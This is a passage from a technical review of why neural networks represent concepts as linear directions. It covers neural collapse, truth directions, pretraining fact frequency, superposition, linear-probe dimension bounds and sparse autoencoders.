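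Small image networks matched several of these predictions, although they did not meet most of the assumptions. Their peak cosine fell as the starting weights got larger, and their final cosine rose with depth. The researchers also switched off the non-linear function in one block of Gemma 4 E2B and measured 18 translation concepts, such as English–Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The cosine rose for all 18, and probe accuracy on new data improved or stayed the same for 17, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

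The cosine also rises from layer to layer in DINOv3, an image model, as the theory predicts, but language models often do best in the middle layers. That doesn't refute the theory, because its prediction about depth depends on the targets, and next tokens may be poor targets for many concepts.

### Structure that fades

The last row of the table is close to a language model's situation. A long text rarely occurs twice in the training data, so each one has a single correct next token, and that label doesn't show that "cat" is more like "dog" than like "treaty".

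Theory predicts that long training on such labels, if they are equally common, ends in neural collapse, where all inputs with the same label end up at one point and the points for different labels are equally far apart. In the example with shapes, the direction from red circle to red square would then be at right angles to the direction from blue circle to blue square. A probe trained on all four combinations could still pick out the squares, but a probe trained only on red shapes could not tell blue squares from blue circles.

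In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) investigated how language models learn similarities under these conditions. In their simplest artificial language, an input might be "768 dark_red small_circle" and the correct output "red_circle". The language had 800 inputs, each with its own number, and eight outputs, one for each combination of two colors and four shapes. The researchers trained transformers of various sizes and compared the similarities between the models' activations with two patterns, one in which inputs are more similar the more attributes they share and another in which only the output label matters.

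Early in training, the activations reflected the attributes of the inputs. After about 30 passes through the data, activations for inputs about red circles were more similar to those for red squares than to those for blue squares, although nothing in the labels required this. In some models, the correlation with the attribute pattern was close to 1. By 10,000 passes, much of this structure had faded and the activations had moved toward the pattern based on labels alone. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so the early structure wasn't caused by too little space.

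Results were similar for two languages that were more complicated. The first used simple sentences in which the subject and verb together determined the kind of object that followed. In the second, the relevant word depended on a grammatical tree. Models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the early structure in the second language, perhaps because they had less room to separate every label.

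Zhao and colleagues also proved a version of this for a much simpler model that adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to a fixed length. Under certain starting conditions, the first step of gradient descent moves this model's representation toward the attribute pattern, because inputs about red things share words. But the collapsed arrangement has the lowest possible loss.

The study doesn't establish that language models have linear concepts because their training stops early. It measured similarities between activations, and activations can be similar in the right way without having parallel differences. Its models were also trained on the same data up to 10,000 times, while large language models are trained on most texts once or a few times. In real text, the first few words also recur with different continuations, which gives a model some of the information about similarity that the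 study's languages left out.

### Why a model would separate true from false

The accounts so far cover concepts such as gender or color, which the next word reveals. Truth is different because a false sentence can use the same kinds of words as a true one. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to track truth because false statements tend to occur together. For example, a writer who has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat.

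They found some support for this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Only 2.09% of the events were certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance, though in only 0.09% of pairs.

To isolate the effect, they trained small transformers on pairs of statements such as "France's capital: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British". In each pair, the answers were either both correct or both random. A model that represents whether the first answer is correct can better predict the second. If there are many possible answers and half the pairs are correct, this information reduces the loss by one bit per prediction. If 99% are correct, it reduces the loss by only about 0.08 bits.

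The simplest version of the model has one layer, and its method can be followed step by step. Attention adds up vectors for the subject and the answer. If the answer matches the fact that the model has memorized, most of these contributions cancel. If it doesn't, something is left over. For "France's capital: Rome", the remainder is roughly:

Italy − France + Paris − Rome

The remainder for "Italy's capital: Paris" is the exact opposite. The midpoint between the remainders for these two false statements is zero, which is also the remainder for a true statement, so no flat boundary can put both false statements on one side and the true ones on the other.

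The next step, layer normalization, rescales each activation to a standard length. Suppose that every activation also contains a part of length 1 that has nothing to do with the facts, and that the four vectors in the remainder each have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for a true statement then has length 1, and the activation for a false one has length √5, or about 2.24. Rescaling both to length 1 leaves the unrelated part at 1 for the true statement but shrinks it to about 0.45 for the false one. A cutoff of 0.7 along the direction of the unrelated part then separates them.

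The same rescaling makes the model more confident in its memorized answer after a true statement, so the direction is useful for prediction. Linearity here comes from a standard component of the architecture together with a pattern in the data.

When all of the model's weights were trained, on data in which 99% of the pairs were true, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches but began to separate true from false only after about 7,500. The separation began later when a larger share of the pairs were true, and it never appeared when all of them were. Small transformers with two, five and nine layers, trained on ordinary English sentences about one kind of fact at a time, also memorized the facts before they separated true from false.

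Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for similar behavior in Llama 3 8B. The probability it gave to the correct answer to a new question was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Moving the activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones tended to raise that probability.

This fits the idea that the model tracks how reliable a text is, but it doesn't show that Llama uses the cancellation described above. The researchers call their small model a proof of concept and say there are probably other ways to learn a truth direction. In that model, "true" means only the answer that usually follows a subject in the training data. The small model's stored facts also never change, so it doesn't explain why the factuality ratings in Gemma 3 reversed during some conversations.

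### How often the model has seen the fact

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in how linearly models represent different relations, and connected these differences to the training data. If training favored linear representations in general, every relation that a model knows well should have one. Lee and colleagues' survey lists the paper as the only empirical analysis of when the linear representation hypothesis holds.

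The study concerns facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let s be a middle-layer activation for "Miles Davis" and o the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The relation "plays the instrument" is linear if one matrix W and one vector b give o ≈ Ws + b for all musicians. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They used this linear map to edit the activation for one musician so that the model would name another musician's instrument. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that worked.

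They did this for 24 relations in three models whose training data are public, and counted how often each subject and its correct answer appeared together in that data. For the two OLMo models, they searched the actual training batches, about 2 trillion tokens, and tested eight versions saved during training.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a subject and its answer appeared together, and lower correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

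A model can also answer factual questions correctly without a linear map for those facts. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but the causality score was 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. In other cases, the linear map formed before the model answered accurately. At one point in training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality score of 65% but an accuracy of 42%.

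The link with frequency is strong enough that the linearity of a relation can be used to estimate roughly how often an answer appears in the training data. The researchers trained a program to do this on OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a program that used only the model's accuracy and confidence. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the program estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

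These results don't show that frequency causes linearity, because frequent relations may also be simpler or more regular than the one between stars and constellations. The saved versions of OLMo rule out one other explanation, that linear maps just need a long time to form, because relations with frequent pairs already had good maps early in training. But Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain the model on changed data, which would be necessary to separate the effect of frequency from that of other properties frequent relations share.

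The result does fit with gradient descent as a cause. In the theory of Jiang and colleagues, word differences line up only in the limit of long training, so the difference between a pair of words seen together 21 times might still point mostly in its initial direction. However, that theory covers directions at the last layer, while Merullo and colleagues measured maps that begin in the middle of the network. A direct test would be to add a few thousand sentences stating the facts of a rare relation to the training data and check whether a linear map appears.

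## Does the network's own computation require linear concepts?

A model might need linear concepts for its own calculations, whatever its training data looks like. Nearly every step in a transformer starts with a matrix multiplication, which is a set of dot products, and a single dot product can pick out a concept that lies along a direction. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. The argument has three premises:

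1. Every neuron and attention head starts by taking dot products with the residual stream.
2. A dot product can isolate a concept that lies along a direction. Other formats need extra neurons or layers.
3. Neurons and layers are limited, and training favors formats that use fewer of them.

The conclusion is that a trained model will store the concepts it uses as directions.

Transformers do start with dot products, apart from some rescaling, but the extra cost of another format can be small. In the Othello network, a disc's color isn't a direction, because it is the product of m (1 for the current player's disc, −1 for the opponent's) and t (1 on Black's turn, −1 on White's). Two neurons could still compute it:

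ReLU(m + t − 1) + ReLU(−m − t − 1)

This is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The network would need two neurons per square and could use the result only in the next layer.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training favors formats that take little computation to read. Gradient descent minimizes the loss, not the number of neurons used, and in recurrent networks it produced the magnitude code, which takes several steps to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three studies of networks that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The first reported a lower loss than a network would get by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest. The second found that this advantage arose because the setup had mixed the inputs into the targets. The third removed the mixing, and training on squared error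 then produced a network that handled half the inputs and ignored the others. When the researchers penalized large errors more heavily, the network learned to share its neurons among all 100 inputs. The solution therefore depended on the loss as well as the architecture.

So the architecture favors representing concepts as directions but doesn't require it. It favors directions only for concepts that a later layer needs to read separately.

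### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

A dot product can read a concept with little computation, but only if other concepts don't affect the result. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models use superposition, in which features have directions that overlap slightly.

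Suppose feature i has the value zᵢ and a direction aᵢ of length one. The activation h is the sum of all the zⱼaⱼ, and its dot product with aᵢ is:

aᵢ·h = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)

The sum runs over every feature except i. It is called interference, and it is zero if the directions are orthogonal.

Interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. If there are many more features than the d dimensions available, a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that the average squared overlap between two feature directions is at least about 1/d. Random directions already come close to this minimum, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

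Interference stays small if few features are active at once. If k features have the value 1 and the rest are 0, each active feature adds about 0.016 or −0.016 to the reading of an inactive one. These contributions partly cancel, so the size of their sum is typically about √(k/d). The table shows this size for a million features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
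|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | Almost certainly none |
| 100 | 0.16 | About 700 |
| 400 | 0.31 | About 55,000 |

With 20 active features, a cutoff of 0.5 separates them from the other 999,980. With 400, the false readings far outnumber the true ones.

A smaller case shows how a ReLU can remove interference between features. Suppose three features have unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, with a value of 1, its readout is 1 and the others' are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. But if all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active. Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this, along with pentagons and other regular shapes, in small trained networks.

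Some indirect evidence suggests that language models use superposition. If interference causes much of a model's loss, and squared overlaps shrink as 1/d, the loss should fall roughly as 1/d as the model's width d increases. In 2025 Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of open-weight language models and found that it fell as 1/d^0.91, close to the prediction. Shi and colleagues point out that this match doesn't show that interference is the cause.

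### Storing features and reading them

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first, linear representation, is that a model stores features in an activation as a weighted sum of feature vectors. The second, linear accessibility, is that a later layer or a researcher can recover each feature's value, to within some tolerance ε, with a fixed linear probe.

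They asked how many dimensions a layer needs if it has m features, of which at most k are active at once. The table leaves out constant factors, some of which depend on ε.

| How the features are read | Enough dimensions | Necessary dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| A search for the sparsest combination that produces the activation | k log(m/k) | – |
| One fixed linear probe per feature | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

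The bound for the search is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The bounds for linear probes are new. In both cases the number of features, m, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because m appears only inside a logarithm. Doubling the number of active features, k, roughly doubles the number of dimensions sufficient for a search but roughly quadruples the number that linear probes need.

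Garg and colleagues show that k² log m dimensions are enough by choosing random directions and using each one as its own probe. With that many dimensions, the overlap between any two directions can be smaller than ε/k, so the total error from k active features can't exceed ε.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the probes can differ from the feature directions. The proof uses a table of the dot products of every probe with every feature direction. Perfect reading would require ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But the table's rank can't exceed d, and by a 2003 theorem of Noga Alon, a low-rank table with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry somewhere else. The same holds within every sufficiently large group of features, so each contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that some probe responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.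 At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces an error larger than ε.

A bias and a ReLU improve the bound by at most a constant factor. A ReLU can remove small false readings, but it can't reverse the order of two readings. So if no cutoff separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, adding a ReLU won't separate them either.

These bounds require the probes to work for every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead studies how well they work for one combination chosen in advance, when the directions are random. About k log m dimensions are then enough. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with a tolerance of 0.5 and no other noise, Garg and colleagues' construction guarantees correct readings for every combination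 of up to four active features. Vompa's formula allows 26 active features in the chosen combination, with at most a 1% chance that any of the million readings is off by more than 0.5.

Vompa's figure is probably more relevant to language models, because they don't encounter every combination. But the figure assumes random directions, and Vompa acknowledges that it is unknown how much language models rely on linear access.

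Reading features accurately doesn't require their directions to be orthogonal either. Each probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the *other* features. Suppose c₁, c₂, p and q are at right angles and have length one, and let:

a₁ = c₁ + 3p, a₂ = c₂ + 3p

b₁ = c₁ + 3q, b₂ = c₂ + 3q

The probe b₁ gives exactly 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and b₂ does the reverse. Yet the two feature directions have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe. Garg and colleagues prove that arrangements like this work for large numbers of features, but not if all the vectors have lengths close to one. The need to read features therefore doesn't force their directions to be nearly orthogonal, though a limit on vector length could.

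### What failed probes and dictionaries mean

Linear accessibility is a stronger claim than linear representation, so a linear probe can fail on a concept that the model represents linearly. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension. One adds 1 to the activation, the other subtracts 1, and they are active independently and equally often. The best linear prediction of either feature explains only half of its variance, however rarely the two are active together. A ReLU recovers each feature correctly unless both are active at the same time.

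*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found a much larger gap in tests where the true features were known. With 10,000 features, linear probes scored below 0.1 on a measure of how well they recovered the features' values. A sparse search that used the true directions scored at least 0.83, even on new combinations of features.

The search requires a list of the directions, though, and nobody has one for a language model. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find the directions, but in the same study many of the ones they learned were substantially wrong. Replacing the encoder with the better search didn't help, because the search still used those wrong directions.

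The encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder also has much the same limits as a linear probe because, as Vompa points out, it processes each activation in a single step. Vompa compared it with encoders that improve their estimates over several steps. On the image model CLIP, the multi-step encoders increased the explained variance from 70% to about 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the model's activations with the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions raised its loss by 0.10. With one of the multi-step methods the loss rose by only 0.04, but with the other it rose by 0.13 when the method used the most steps.

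Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also proved the bounds, give a more optimistic result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sums of a few features and that some method, not necessarily linear, can recover those features. If the data also contain varied enough combinations of features, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features. They also prove that, under further conditions, dictionaries that are too small should still recover the most common features.

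This predicts that dictionaries of different sizes will share many features. Peng and colleagues tested it on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 units had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 units. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of data shared 26% to 59% of their features. The proportion of principal components shared was mostly zero and never above 15%.

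That is more agreement than the earlier results on unstable and splitting features suggest. But shared features may still not be the model's own, and the same is true of features that are stable across training runs. Real text also lacks many combinations of features, so the uniqueness theorem may not apply to it.

### Which concepts would be expensive?

A concept with many mutually exclusive values, such as the name of a city, needs a direction for each value but adds only one to k, because only one value is active at a time. With Garg and colleagues' construction, about 220 dimensions are enough to keep all the overlaps among a million directions below 0.5. If nothing else is active, a cutoff of 0.5 then identifies the right value.

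Using those values is harder than storing them. A layer with 10,000 neurons can take only 10,000 dot products, so it can't check a million directions separately. Separate directions also don't encode how the values are related, such as which day comes after Monday. A circle does this in two dimensions, but the values become harder to tell apart as their number grows. With 100 values on the circle, each would have a dot product of 1 with its own direction and 0.998 with its nearest neighbors' directions. For the seven days of the week, the second number is 0.62. Interference from just 20 active features could hide a difference of 0.002.

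Lee and colleagues list cases that suggest the number of values isn't the main obstacle. Merullo and colleagues, who linked linearity to frequency in the training data, found a linear map from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their CEOs, although both relations have many possible answers. The survey also lists LLaMA-3 70B's representation of the periodic table as a spiral, another case where the values have an order that separate directions would not preserve.

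A representation that only adds up properties can't record bindings, which are the facts about which properties belong to which object. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" have the same four properties, so their sums are identical. A model could distinguish them by having a direction for each combination, such as "red square", or by keeping the two objects at different token positions, where their properties aren't added together.

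A layer can store directions for many more combinations of features than a network of the same width can compute. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that have to detect pairs of features, such as "red" and "square". A layer of width n can store exponentially many of these combinations. But suppose a network design has a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, and must be able to compute any chosen list of pairs just by changing its weights. Then the list can't be longer than about n²/log n, up to a constant factor, because the weights have to specify the list and each layer has only about n² of them.

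The limit applies to designs that must handle any list, and a particular list may require far fewer resources. Some evidence suggests that trained models avoid separate directions for combinations. The language models that Zhou studied used the position of a fact in a list instead of the person it was about, and the Othello network's directions for squares and their states were built from shared parts. Neither study measured the resources that the alternatives would have required.

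A successful probe for "red square" wouldn't show that a model has bound the two properties. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that suitable random one-layer networks already make every such pair linearly readable.

Variables that are active in almost every text, such as formality, are the hardest to put in superposition because they always interfere. If 5,000 independent variables with equal variance are always active in a space of 4,096 dimensions, linear probes must together lose at least 904 variables' worth of variance. A model can still give a few hundred such variables ordinary directions, but each would use up a whole dimension.

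In a simplified model from 2022 by Adam Scherlis and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also review, sharing dimensions is worthwhile only for features whose kurtosis is above 3. A feature's kurtosis is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average square. If a feature is equally often 1 and −1 when active, and otherwise 0, its kurtosis is one divided by the fraction of the time it is active, so it would have to be active less than a third of the time to share dimensions.

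Correlated variables can need fewer dimensions. Prieto and colleagues show that if all the variation in a set of variables fits into d dimensions, a linear decoder can recover every variable exactly, even if there are more than d of them. This depends on the usual correlations, such as the one between "December" and "Christmas". Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination where those correlations could mislead the decoder.
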